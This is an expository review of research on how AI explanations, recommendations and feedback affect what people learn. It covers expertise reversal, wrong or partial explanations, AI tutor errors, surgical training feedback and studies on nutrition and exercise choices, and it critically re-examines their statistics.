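Educational psychologists have studied for decades how the right amount of help depends on what a learner already knows. One of the main findings is that teaching methods that work very well for beginners can stop working, or even do harm, as learners gain experience. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues named this the expertise reversal effect. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) review the evidence for it in *The expertise reversal effect*.

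Some of that evidence came from apprentices learning to read electrical diagrams. Beginners could make little sense of a diagram alone and learned more when it had explanatory text built into it. As the apprentices gained experience, the advantage of the text shrank, and eventually they learned more from the diagram by itself.

The usual explanation involves working memory. A beginner has no organised knowledge of circuits, so the text supplies connections they would otherwise have to search for. An experienced apprentice already knows those connections but still has to read the text and match it to what they know, which uses up attention. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes a second possibility, based on motivation. Support can make a beginner feel more competent, but it may make an expert feel less independent.

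The same article describes a recent meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. On average, beginners learned more with more help, and advanced learners did better with less.

An average can hide opposite effects on different learners. Suppose an explanation raises beginners' scores by 10 points and lowers experienced learners' scores by 10 points. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the explanatory effect is zero. Researchers who look only at the average would conclude that the explanation did nothing, even though it was harmful for half the people who read it. They therefore have good reason to look at subgroups, provided that they choose them in advance and recruit enough people for each.

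Many studies of expertise reversal compare more guidance with less, and the group with less guidance may still get some explanation. If the group with more guidance does worse, the study shows that one way of teaching is worse than another. The explanation counts as harmful only if the other group learned unaided. The comparison between diagrams with and without text comes close to meeting this condition.

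Expertise reversal does not explain the harm in the Island Game well. It predicts harm where learners already know what to do, but the reported harm was on three-move wins, the hardest positions. The same people also seemed to benefit from explanations of two-move wins, which they presumably found easier. If both effects are real, explanations can harm beginners by being too demanding, and experienced people by repeating what they already know.

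### Novices and experts with an AI teammate

Explanations can also distract people while they work. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people to build a four-level, 89-piece house in Minecraft as quickly as possible. Participants built it once alone, then three more times with an AI teammate that collected and crafted materials.

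Participants completed three rounds in random order, and the teammate behaved the same way in each. In one round they got no explanation, in another they saw a short phrase describing what the teammate was doing, and in the third they saw a decision tree showing how the teammate chose its actions.

In an earlier test, Paleja and colleagues showed 48 other people recordings of the game, pausing every two minutes to ask questions. Both the phrase and the tree helped people understand what the AI teammate was doing, but only the tree made them significantly better at predicting what it would do next.

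The builders' solo times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished significantly sooner with the phrase than with no explanation, and also sooner than with the tree. The tree gave people more insight into the AI but did not measurably help novices. Experts took longer with explanations. They were also slower when they saw the AI's guesses about their actions as well as the reasons for its choices.

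This matches the direction of the expertise reversal effect. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the teammate already behaved much as experts expected, so reading about it took attention and taught them little. Yet participants as a whole rated the teammate with the decision tree as more intelligent than the one that gave no explanation, and felt closer to it. Favourable ratings did not mean better performance, as was also true of the language models' grades in the fault-finding study.

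The evidence that explanations slowed experts down is fragile. Paleja and colleagues report a t-value of 2.09 with 33 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.044. Those degrees of freedom would fit 34 comparisons, two for each of the 17 experts (phrase against no explanation, and tree against no explanation). Both comparisons use the expert's same round without explanations, so they are not independent. If an expert happened to build quickly in that round, both explanations would seem to have slowed them down.

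When times vary equally and independently from round to round, two comparisons that share a baseline have a correlation of 0.5. Allowing for this would reduce the t-value to

2.09 / √1.5 ≈ 1.71.

With 17 people, that gives a p-value of about 0.11, which is not significant. The researchers also divided people into experts and novices after seeing the data, but they based the division on solo times from before anyone used the AI, which is safer than using a score recorded after teaching.

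The experiment isolated the effect of the explanations, since the teammate was otherwise the same. But it measured how fast people worked with the AI present, and nobody had to build a house alone afterwards. The explanations described the AI's behaviour and did not teach people how to build. The experts' slower times therefore show that reading the explanations slowed them down during a timed task, but they may not have lost any skill.

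### Why the results point in different directions

In Minecraft, explanations helped novices but seemed to slow experts down. In the fault-finding study, only the learners who did well at the start seemed to benefit.

| Evidence | Who seemed to benefit | Who seemed to do worse | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical apprentices, reviewed by Sweller and colleagues | Beginners, from text added to diagrams | More experienced apprentices | Learning |
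| Paleja and colleagues | Novices, from a short phrase | Experts | Building time with the AI present |
| Fault-finding study | Strong starters, from the experts' text | No group showed a significant loss | Test scores without the AI |

The results may be compatible, because starting well on a new task is different from being an expert. The strong starters in the fault-finding study were members of the public who were new to the problem, and probably few were electricians. They may have picked up the basics quickly enough to follow a short explanation while still having plenty to learn from it. Weak starters may have been too confused by the circuits to use the same explanation. If so, an explanation helps most when people know enough to understand it but still need it.

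Neither experiment can test this idea. The fault-finding study has no clear group of experts, and everyone in the Minecraft study had played the game for at least 20 hours, so it had no complete beginners. A better test would measure people's knowledge before any teaching and recruit enough beginners, hobbyists and trained electricians to compare the explanation with unaided learning within each group. If the idea is right, hobbyists would gain the most, and the explanation would do little for electricians or slow them down.

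*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that an AI that makes discoveries should track what each scientist already knows and adapt its teaching to fit. This is sensible in principle, but existing experiments do not give a reliable rule for doing so. A system based on the Minecraft results would offer explanations to people who perform poorly and withhold them from people who perform well, while one based on the fault-finding results would do the opposite. Any such system would also need a good measure of prior knowledge, since a person who gets the first question right may be an expert, a quick learner or a lucky guesser.

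## Explanations that are wrong or cover only part of a skill

The explanations in the Island Game were correct, and the main theory is that they did harm because people could not take them in. A short, clear explanation can also do harm if it is wrong, and a learner who remembers all of it may be worse off than one who forgets it. Accurate feedback that covers only part of a skill can make people better in some respects and worse in others.

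### Faithful and unfaithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer. A faithful explanation can still teach something false, because the model may have learned a false pattern.

Suppose a model learns to recognise Art Deco buildings, which typically have straight lines and zigzag ornament. Most of the Art Deco buildings in its training photographs were taken at night, so its answers depend on whether the sky is dark. "Art Deco, because the sky is dark" would be a faithful explanation of the model's answer, but a student who believed it would learn a rule that fails in daylight.

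Now suppose the model's answers depend on the zigzags, as they should, but the explanation reads "Art Deco, because of the curving, plant-like ornament". This explanation is unfaithful, and it also teaches a false rule, since such ornament is typical of another style, Art Nouveau.

The two faults can cancel out for a student. If the model relies on the dark sky but the explanation mentions zigzags, the student still learns a true fact about architecture, even though the explanation misdescribes the model. Someone checking whether the model is safe to use would need an explanation that is faithful to the model.

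Unfaithful explanations are a particular risk with language models, which can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that these reasons often don't reflect how the model reached its answer. In the fault-finding study, the text that reversed a relation in Hopper's rule was also unfaithful.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

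Spitzer and colleagues also tested what people learn when an AI gives correct answers with wrong explanations. They asked 160 people in the United States to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Everyone read a correct description of each style, then classified six buildings alone, twelve more under one of four conditions, and a final six alone. The researchers randomly assigned people to the conditions and analysed 40 in each:

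- no AI
- the AI's answer only
- the AI's answer with a correct explanation
- the AI's answer with a wrong explanation

The AI's answers were always right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote explanations of at most three sentences, and the researchers checked them. The wrong explanations justified the answer with features of the other styles, but still mentioned things visible in the photograph. Participants could click a button to reread the correct descriptions.

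| Condition | Correct during the AI stage | Correct alone afterwards | Change from first test to last, in points | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| Answers only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| Answers with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| Answers with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

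Spitzer and colleagues' data did not support their prediction that wrong explanations would lower people's scores once they no longer had the AI. People who had read wrong explanations scored 12 points higher on the final test than people who had never had the AI.

People who saw only the AI's answers are a more useful comparison. Those answers were always right, so these people were in effect studying correctly labeled examples, which is close to unaided learning. People given wrong explanations scored 2.1 points lower than this group (95% confidence interval about −13 to +9). The study therefore detected no harm to people's ability to classify buildings, but it could have missed a moderate loss.

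Correct explanations did not clearly help either. The group that received them improved no more than the group that saw only answers. It had the highest final score, but it had also started highest.

The wrong explanations had a clearer effect on what people wrote. At the end, participants described and explained each style in their own words, and a language model graded their responses. Its grades agreed well with those of two human coders. People given wrong explanations scored significantly lower than people who saw only answers (p = 0.046, corrected for multiple comparisons). They also scored slightly lower than people with no AI, but that difference was not significant.

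The published t-values imply the following effect sizes, in standard deviations. A negative number means that the group with wrong explanations did worse.

| Wrong explanations compared with | During the AI stage | Alone afterwards | Describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | +1.26 | +0.50 | −0.16 |
| Answers only | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.49 |
| Answers with correct explanations | −0.53 | −0.39 | −0.37 |

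Only two of the losses, −0.53 and −0.49, were significant. Spitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a loss but not a gain. This is defensible because they had predicted losses, but an ordinary two-sided test would raise the p-value for the written descriptions from 0.046 to about 0.09.

Spitzer and colleagues call their finding a misinformation effect, after earlier research in which misleading information distorted people's memories of an event. Their evidence supports a narrow version of this effect, since people who read wrong reasons described the styles less well but identified the buildings about as well as people who had read no reasons. These results are compatible because people can learn what a style looks like from labelled photographs without being able to list its features. Players of the Island Game similarly found winning moves without being able to state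 the rule.

In their abstract, the researchers claim more broadly that wrong explanations also impaired people's ability to do the task. They point to how far scores fell after people lost the AI, which was 22.7 points for people with wrong explanations and 22.5 points for people who had seen only answers. Anyone who has been following perfect answers is likely to do worse without them, so the fall is poor evidence about the explanations.

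The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and each person's explanations were either all right or all wrong. In practice people get a mixture. A companion study, *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), came closer to this by showing each of 136 people both correct and incorrect explanations while they identified birds. The AI's answers could also be wrong, and the explanations were either text or example pictures. Participants first identified each bird alone and then saw the AI's advice. Incorrect explanations affected how well people relied on the AI and how well person and AI performed together. But nobody was tested after the AI was removed, so the study cannot show what people learned.

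### Beliefs that outlast the AI

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, found stronger evidence of lasting damage, even though their explanations were meant to be faithful. They asked 607 people to play a lending game. In each round, the player saw ten traits of a borrower, such as competitiveness and patience, and decided whether to lend 10 units of money. The player got 20 units back if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay.

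Players first made ten decisions alone. For the next twenty, an AI predicted whether each borrower would repay. One group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw coloured bars showing how much each trait had raised or lowered the prediction. The bars came from LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model with a simple formula for cases similar to the one at hand. Everyone then judged the first ten borrowers again without the AI. Nobody found out during the game which borrowers had repaid.

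| Group | Best decisions, alone at the start | With the AI | Alone at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions with explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The group with explanations did significantly worse than the other group, both with the AI and after losing it.

Much of the trouble came from one trait, competitiveness. The bars showed that it counted against a borrower, which players already tended to believe, and they began to give it too much weight. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, players with explanations rejected the prediction 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players without them. The prediction already accounted for competitiveness and nine other traits, so players with explanations were in effect counting competitiveness twice. At the end, they still lent to the most competitive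 borrowers less often than players without explanations did (44.7% compared with 54.7%).

The explanations did less to correct mistaken beliefs. Players initially gave the most weight to agreeableness, which the bars showed to be almost irrelevant. They relied on it less while they could see the bars, then went back to relying on it as they had before.

Players who were given explanations later did worse without help than the comparison group, and the explanations were the only planned difference between the groups. This result does not quite meet Ai and colleagues' definition of harm, because the comparison group learned from an AI's fallible predictions instead of correct answers. The experiment also had no group without AI, although players with explanations finished about four points below their own starting score.

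Bauer and colleagues then tested whether beliefs people learn from explanations carry over to another task. They recruited 153 professionals from the German real-estate industry, who estimated prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in city, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted for the Green party. Some professionals worked alone, some saw an AI's price predictions, and some also saw how much each feature had added to or subtracted from the predicted price. On average, a high share of Green voters added about €650 and a low share subtracted about €610.

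Green votes may be more common in the expensive parts of these two cities, but they presumably don't make a flat more expensive. If so, people would learn only a local correlation from a faithful explanation. To see whether they would apply it elsewhere, the researchers asked each professional to price one flat, without the AI's help, in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market.

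| Group | Average estimate, few Green voters | Average estimate, many Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | €4,752 | €5,231 | €479 |
| Predictions only | €5,141 | €4,600 | −€541 |
| Predictions with explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 | €2,952 |

People who had seen explanations apparently still used the Green-voter rule when they estimated prices in Chemnitz. The evidence is stronger for districts with few Green voters, where their estimates differed from the other groups' at the 5% level, than for districts with many, where the differences were significant only at the 10% level. But their estimates were not significantly further from the real prices than the other groups', so the experiment doesn't show that carrying the rule over did harm.

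Despite their expertise, the professionals shifted their beliefs about 50% further towards an explanation when it agreed with what they already thought. The difference was larger among those who had been confident to begin with. A wrong explanation may therefore do the most harm when it confirms an existing mistake.

### Mistakes by AI tutors

AI tutors make some mistakes that students are likely to notice and others that sound right. The 2025 paper *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* describes both in a language model's feedback on statistics exams. In one case, the feedback on a table of cat and dog owners mentioned birds and fish. In eight others, the model confused categories that have a natural order, such as small, medium and large, with categories that have none. The researchers expected convincing mistakes to do more lasting damage but did not test this.

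In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues tested how well learners cope with such mistakes by planting factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even though they had an online textbook, a search engine and a small cash incentive to report problems.

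Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for learners whose chatbot made none. The errors lowered scores more among learners who knew less about statistics. But everyone could use the chatbot while solving these problems, so learners may have scored low because they copied its errors, not because they learned less.

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, tested 252 learners before and after a lesson of twelve maths problems. Each learner got feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or got no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more than those who got none, as did learners whose feedback was always right. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not.

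The learners who received consistently wrong feedback were more confused and spent longer on the task. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the mistakes and thought harder about the problems. The extra time alone might have helped, and some learners may have remembered the questions, which were the same before and after. Still, the result fits earlier research on worked examples that contain errors, which Nagashima (2026) cites as evidence that wrong information does not always hurt learning.

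A mistake may be useful if the learner spots it and harmful otherwise. Learners soon have reason to doubt feedback that is always wrong, but if it is wrong only half the time, they may not know which half to trust. Feedback that is always wrong is also an extreme case. ChatGPT got about a third of algebra and statistics problems wrong in 2024 research described by The Hechinger Report, and models have become far more accurate since. Rarer mistakes will mislead fewer people, but they may give learners less reason to check.

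A tutor can also misjudge the student's answer. The chatbot errors classified in *EduWild* (2026) include accepting a wrong answer, such as 7 × 8 = 54, and marking a right answer wrong. These errors could be worse than a bad explanation, because even people who ignore explanations need to know which answers are correct.

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested two remedies. Shorter answers helped learners detect faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every answer doesn't show learners which ones are wrong, and learners who stop using the chatbot also lose its correct help. Spitzer and colleagues propose flagging only the explanations that are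 likely to be wrong, but they have not tested this.

Another remedy is to have people check an AI tutor's work. In a trial in British classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised LearnLM, a language model for teaching, and could rewrite its messages. Students corrected their mistakes 94.9% of the time with a human tutor, about as often with supervised LearnLM, and 86.8% of the time with pre-written hints. No group used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial cannot show how much harm the supervisors prevented.

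### Feedback on four measures of surgical skill

Some of the best evidence on partial feedback comes from surgical training. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) examined how 46 medical students learned to remove a brain tumour on a virtual-reality simulator. It used data from a randomised trial reported in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022).

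A machine-learning program had analysed 270 measures of performance and selected the four most closely associated with expertise:

- the rate of bleeding
- the greatest force applied with the non-dominant hand
- the greatest acceleration of the non-dominant hand
- the distance between the tips of the two instruments

Each student performed five simulated operations. After each one, 23 students got feedback on these measures, with videos of good and poor performance. The other 23 practised without feedback. The researchers used recordings of 14 neurosurgeons to set a standard for each measure.

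The students with feedback reached the surgeons' standard on all four measures, but their technique also changed in other ways. Of the 180 measures analysed, 62 changed significantly in this group between the first operation and the last. Ten of those also changed among students without feedback, which left 52 unintended changes.

By the end, students with feedback did less damage to healthy brain tissue than students without it, and met the surgeons' standard on that measure. But they ended up further than the other students from the surgeons' standard on two other measures. They moved their dominant hand more slowly than the students without feedback, by about half the surgeons' average speed, and removed the tumour more slowly, by about a third of the surgeons' average rate. The gap in tumour removal arose because students without feedback got faster while those with feedback did not significantly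 improve.

The feedback may have caused this by encouraging students to use less force and less acceleration and to keep the instruments closer together. It came only after each operation and gave no guidance about when to speed up. Fazlollahi and colleagues suggest that the effects of instructions that always push in the same direction probably accumulate over repeated attempts. The feedback on acceleration concerned only the non-dominant hand, but students seem to have slowed the dominant hand as well.

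The count of 52 is less reliable than the main examples. Chance alone would make about nine of the 180 tests significant, and the researchers did not correct for this. They also based the count on separate tests of each group's changes.

The evidence for the losses in speed is stronger because the researchers compared the two groups directly. A strict correction for 180 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0003. The published confidence intervals imply p-values below that threshold for both slower hand movement and slower tumour removal. The implied p-value for reduced damage to healthy tissue is about 0.0008, so the evidence for that benefit is weaker than the evidence for the losses in speed.

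It is less clear that the slower students were worse surgeons. Experts who did not know which students had received feedback rated the feedback group higher overall, and even rated their movements as more economical. Working slowly may be sensible for a beginner if it protects healthy tissue. It would be a problem if the students stayed slow, but the researchers did not follow them long enough to find out. The researchers also compared feedback only with no feedback, so their results cannot separate the effect of the four targets from that of the videos.

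A later trial, *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, randomly assigned 97 trainees to AI feedback during the operation, in-person teaching by an expert, or no real-time feedback. The AI group had the highest composite performance score, and experts rated it about the same as the group with a human teacher. But a composite score can rise while one of its parts falls, so researchers would need to compare the groups on hand speed and tumour removal separately to find out whether real-time feedback avoids the earlier side effects.

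## Explanations given together with the answer

Many decision-support systems show a recommendation together with the reasons for it. People can finish the task using the recommendation alone, so they can skip the reasons. If they do, they learn nothing from the explanation, even if it is correct.

*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of someone judging whether a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, when the only evidence comes from a trial in trained athletes. Reading the evidence gives them practice in asking whether a study tested the right people. If they trust the assistant, they can copy its verdict and give the same answer without that practice.

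Research on navigation aids had found a similar pattern. In one experiment, people using a map that showed their location found their way equally well with or without arrows telling them where to turn, but those without arrows learned more about the route and the area. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether an AI's recommendations have the same effect as the arrows.

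### Choosing between two meals

Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on knowing one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Everyone answered 24 questions, three on each of eight facts. The first question on a fact measured what people already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third measured what they had learned.

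Each of the three main experiments compared one kind of AI help with two kinds of feedback:

- **Right-or-wrong feedback.** People answered and were told "Correct" or "Not quite".
- **Feedback with an explanation.** People also read the relevant fact after they answered.

Everyone received all three kinds of help, each for different facts, so the researchers could compare each person's results across the three. With only two meals to choose from, being told "Not quite" reveals the right answer, so right-or-wrong feedback is close to unaided learning.

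In the first experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation together with the explanation. In the second, they chose a meal before seeing the recommendation and explanation, and could then change their choice. In the third, they saw the explanation without a recommendation, so they had to work out for themselves which meal it supported.

Gajos and Mamykina scored learning as a share of the improvement that was possible. Someone who goes from answering a third of the questions correctly to answering two thirds correctly has made half the possible improvement and scores 0.5. If someone gets worse, the formula divides the drop by their first score instead.

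| AI help | Number of people | Learning with AI help | Learning with right-or-wrong feedback | Learning with feedback and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own choice first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's choices while they had it. The improvements were 0.341, 0.391 and 0.422 on the same scale, compared with 0.110 to 0.178 for questions without AI help. But only the explanation on its own led to significantly more learning than right-or-wrong feedback (p = 0.0007). A replication with new participants reached the same conclusions. The paper gives the replication's sample size as both 270 and 300, and the gender breakdown adds up to 300.

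The above-zero scores for right-or-wrong feedback do not prove that people learned from it, because the formula is slightly lopsided when there are only a few questions. Someone who goes from one right out of two to both right scores 1, while someone who does the reverse scores −0.5. People who get most questions right will therefore average a little above zero even if they learn nothing, so the differences between conditions matter more than the scores themselves.

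### The same explanation in different places

Comparing the two feedback conditions shows that the explanations could help people learn. Adding an explanation to right-or-wrong feedback raised learning by 0.14 to 0.20 in the three experiments, a significant difference each time. In the first experiment, adding the same explanations to the AI's recommendations barely improved learning.

People who chose first also failed to learn more. Choosing first had reduced people's reliance on AI in earlier work, and Gajos and Mamykina had expected it to make them think harder about the explanation. They suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the recommended meal without thinking hard about the explanation. People may also pay more attention to feedback on their own answer than to optional advice, or take an explanation less seriously when it comes from an AI.

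The lack of feedback does not seem to explain the results better than the recommendations do. After getting AI help, people were told only that their response had been recorded, not whether it was correct. The same was true when people saw only the explanation, yet they learned about as much from it as from feedback with an explanation.

No experiment directly compared the explanation alone with the recommendation and explanation together, which weakens this argument. The argument relies instead on comparing the first experiment, where most participants were unpaid volunteers, with the third, where most were paid workers. Judging by the published test statistics, the advantage over right-or-wrong feedback was larger in the third experiment by only about two standard errors. The replication used volunteers and found effects of a similar size, so the difference in participants is less likely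 to explain the larger advantage.

The green arrows on the screen also differed, pointing to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended meal otherwise. Gajos and Mamykina doubt that this mattered much, because people learned from explanations in the feedback condition without any arrows.

The simulated AI was always right, although the researchers told participants that it would sometimes be wrong. The lack of learning in the first two experiments is more striking because people had perfect advice. It also remains unclear how well the explanation-only design would work with an AI that makes mistakes. The decisions had no consequences, the participants had no special expertise in nutrition, and they answered the final questions within minutes of receiving help.

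None of the experiments found harm. Compared with right-or-wrong feedback, learning was 0.017 higher when the recommendation and explanation appeared together and 0.036 lower when people chose first. Neither difference was significant. People missed a chance to learn but did not lose knowledge they already had.

### Telling bees apart

In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) tested whether 1,200 online workers learned to identify three species of wild bee from photographs. The species differ in the colour and texture of the thorax and abdomen. Participants labelled ten photographs alone, then ten with help from an image-recognition model, then ten more alone.

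The researchers divided participants into six groups of 200. One saw only the model's prediction, and another also saw how confident the model was. The other four saw both, along with an explanation. For two of these groups, the explanation was a set of image patches marking the visual features that had mattered to the model. The other two saw the three most similar photographs from its training data.

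All six groups were more accurate with the model's help, but none was noticeably better on the last ten photographs than on the first ten. Even during the assisted stage, the explanations had no clear advantage over the prediction alone, and some explanations led people to accept more wrong predictions.

The study gives only limited information about learning. Every group had the model's help, so the study doesn't show whether people would have learned anything from 30 photographs without it. The researchers acknowledge that fatigue may have hidden some improvement. Participants could also look back at a labelled example of each species throughout, so they had less to remember.

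The design could also have hidden harm, because the researchers planned to exclude anyone who got fewer than three photographs right in any of the three stages. A person guessing among three species has about a 30% chance of scoring that low in each stage. If the model's help had left some people unable to tell the bees apart, the rule would have removed many of them from the results.

### Explanations and feedback on outcomes

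People can check an explanation against the right answer if they later learn it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 studies in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues to examine whether such feedback matters when people and AI work together.

They measured synergy, which is the performance of the person and AI together minus that of whichever does better alone. Suppose a person gets 70% of cases right, the AI gets 80%, and together they get 76%. The person has gained six points from the AI, but synergy is negative four points because the AI would have done better alone.

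| Studies' conditions | Number of results | Average synergy, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback on outcomes | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

When people got explanations without feedback, human-AI teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. With feedback, the teams tended to do better, although the interval includes zero. Feedback made little difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

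This evidence is correlational because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Researchers who give feedback may also choose different tasks, recruit different people or use more accurate AI systems, and any of these could affect synergy. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the original meta-analysis's other variables added, and the direction of the results stayed the same. These checks can't account for differences that the studies didn't record.

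The 24 results in the first row also come from only four studies. Ten studies gave feedback, and four of those included explanations. One unusual task could therefore strongly influence the average.

Synergy is weak evidence of learning because it is measured while people still have the AI's help. With feedback, people might learn when to trust the AI without getting better at the task. The nutrition experiments did measure later performance. In them, people learned from an explanation that came with feedback on their own answers, but the researchers never added feedback to the AI's advice.

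A diagnostic experiment by Cabitza and Vicente comes closer to the missing test. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's later accuracy without AI depended on how the AI had supported them, particularly on whether they had received feedback on each case. Cabitza and Vicente interpret the difference as a transfer of knowledge, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues caution that people may instead have become more inclined to give a particular answer.

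An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a student detects 60% of diseased cases and wrongly diagnoses disease in 20% of healthy ones. After training, the figures are 80% and 40%. The student looks much better if the test includes only diseased cases. Psychologists separate the two possibilities by calculating sensitivity, which measures how well someone tells the two kinds of case apart:

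d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. Sensitivity is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 before training and 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 afterwards, so the student has learned only to diagnose disease more often. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment that scores sensitivity separately from how readily people say yes. In one of its five conditions, people explore the evidence without receiving a recommendation.

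### Withholding the recommendation

If people skip explanations because they already have the answer, withholding the answer should help. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using a simulated AI that was wrong on 4 of 15 questions. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. They answered 9 questions alone, 15 under one of six conditions, and 9 more alone. One condition showed a recommendation and explanation for every question, and another showed only the explanation.

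When the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but unhelpful. For example, if someone wanted to become more flexible, the explanation might be that running would make full use of their fitness.

The researchers analysed the results by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations (p = 0.04). They also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. People with a high need for cognition learned about the same amount either way.

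This fits the idea that some people skip the reasons when they have the answer, while others read them anyway. But the evidence is weak, because among the 964 participants, learning did not differ significantly across the six conditions in either group. The nutrition experiments also fit this idea less well, because people with a high need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than people with a low one (0.388 compared with 0.255). Both results could be true if people with a low need for cognition try harder when the answer is withheld but still learn less than people with a high one.

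An explanation can also reveal the answer. If only one set of exercises includes pilates, the sentence "pilates supports flexibility goals" identifies that set. Someone who notices this can choose correctly without considering why flexibility matters for the person in question. The explanation-only design may therefore require very little thought in some tasks.

Conversations with chatbots show a similar pattern. Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied 139 people in one problem-solving game and 111 in another. People tended to do better on their own afterward if the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had given them the next move. The researchers did not assign these kinds of help at random, so people who were already struggling may have received more moves.

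*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a more direct test, in which people judge whether claims are true. One group would see the AI's verdict and explanation immediately. Another would see the evidence and make a judgment before getting the same verdict and explanation. A third would practise without AI. Because the first two groups would get the same advice, its quality could not explain a difference in their later performance. Unlike the second nutrition experiment, this test would give people evidence to examine before they make a judgment.

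### Explaining the likely mistake

Another remedy is to keep the recommendation but write an explanation that people are more likely to think about. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with one a person would probably make.

One question concerned Natalie, a retired woman of 62 who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed the reasons for choosing pilates. The contrastive version first noted that many people would choose resistance training, then explained that it builds muscle well but does less for flexibility. The researchers predicted this mistake with a simple model trained on choices that other people had made without help.

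Participants chose among seven exercises. They answered five questions alone, then fourteen under one of five conditions, and finally five more alone. The simulated AI was right 71.4% of the time. The final scores below are adjusted for participants' initial scores.

| Condition | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Recommendation with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Recommendation compared with a random alternative | 41% |
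| Own choice first, then compared with the recommendation | 43% |
| Recommendation compared with a predicted mistake | 47% |

People who saw the predicted mistake did significantly better than those who got an ordinary explanation (p = 0.02, corrected for multiple comparisons). The eight-point difference is less than half a question per person, but it shows that people can learn from an explanation even when the recommendation is next to it. Predicting the mistake may not have been essential, since the advantage over showing a random alternative was not significant (p = 0.09).

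The comparison with no AI is less reliable. The researchers excluded people who got fewer than 20% of the questions right, but only in the groups with AI. People without help averaged about 30%, so the no-AI group probably included many low scorers of the kind excluded from the other groups. This would exaggerate the benefit of every kind of AI help. Comparisons between two groups with AI are less affected, because the same rule applied to both.

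The nutrition experiments suggest that contrast alone is not enough for people to learn from explanations. Gajos and Mamykina also designed their explanations to give only the fact that favoured one meal over the other, yet people learned nothing measurable from them when a recommendation was present. The explanations in the exercise study differed by naming a specific wrong choice. Participants in that study also saw fourteen explanations about the same few considerations, such as goals and intensity, while the nutrition participants got help with each fact only once.

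### When the answer is worth studying

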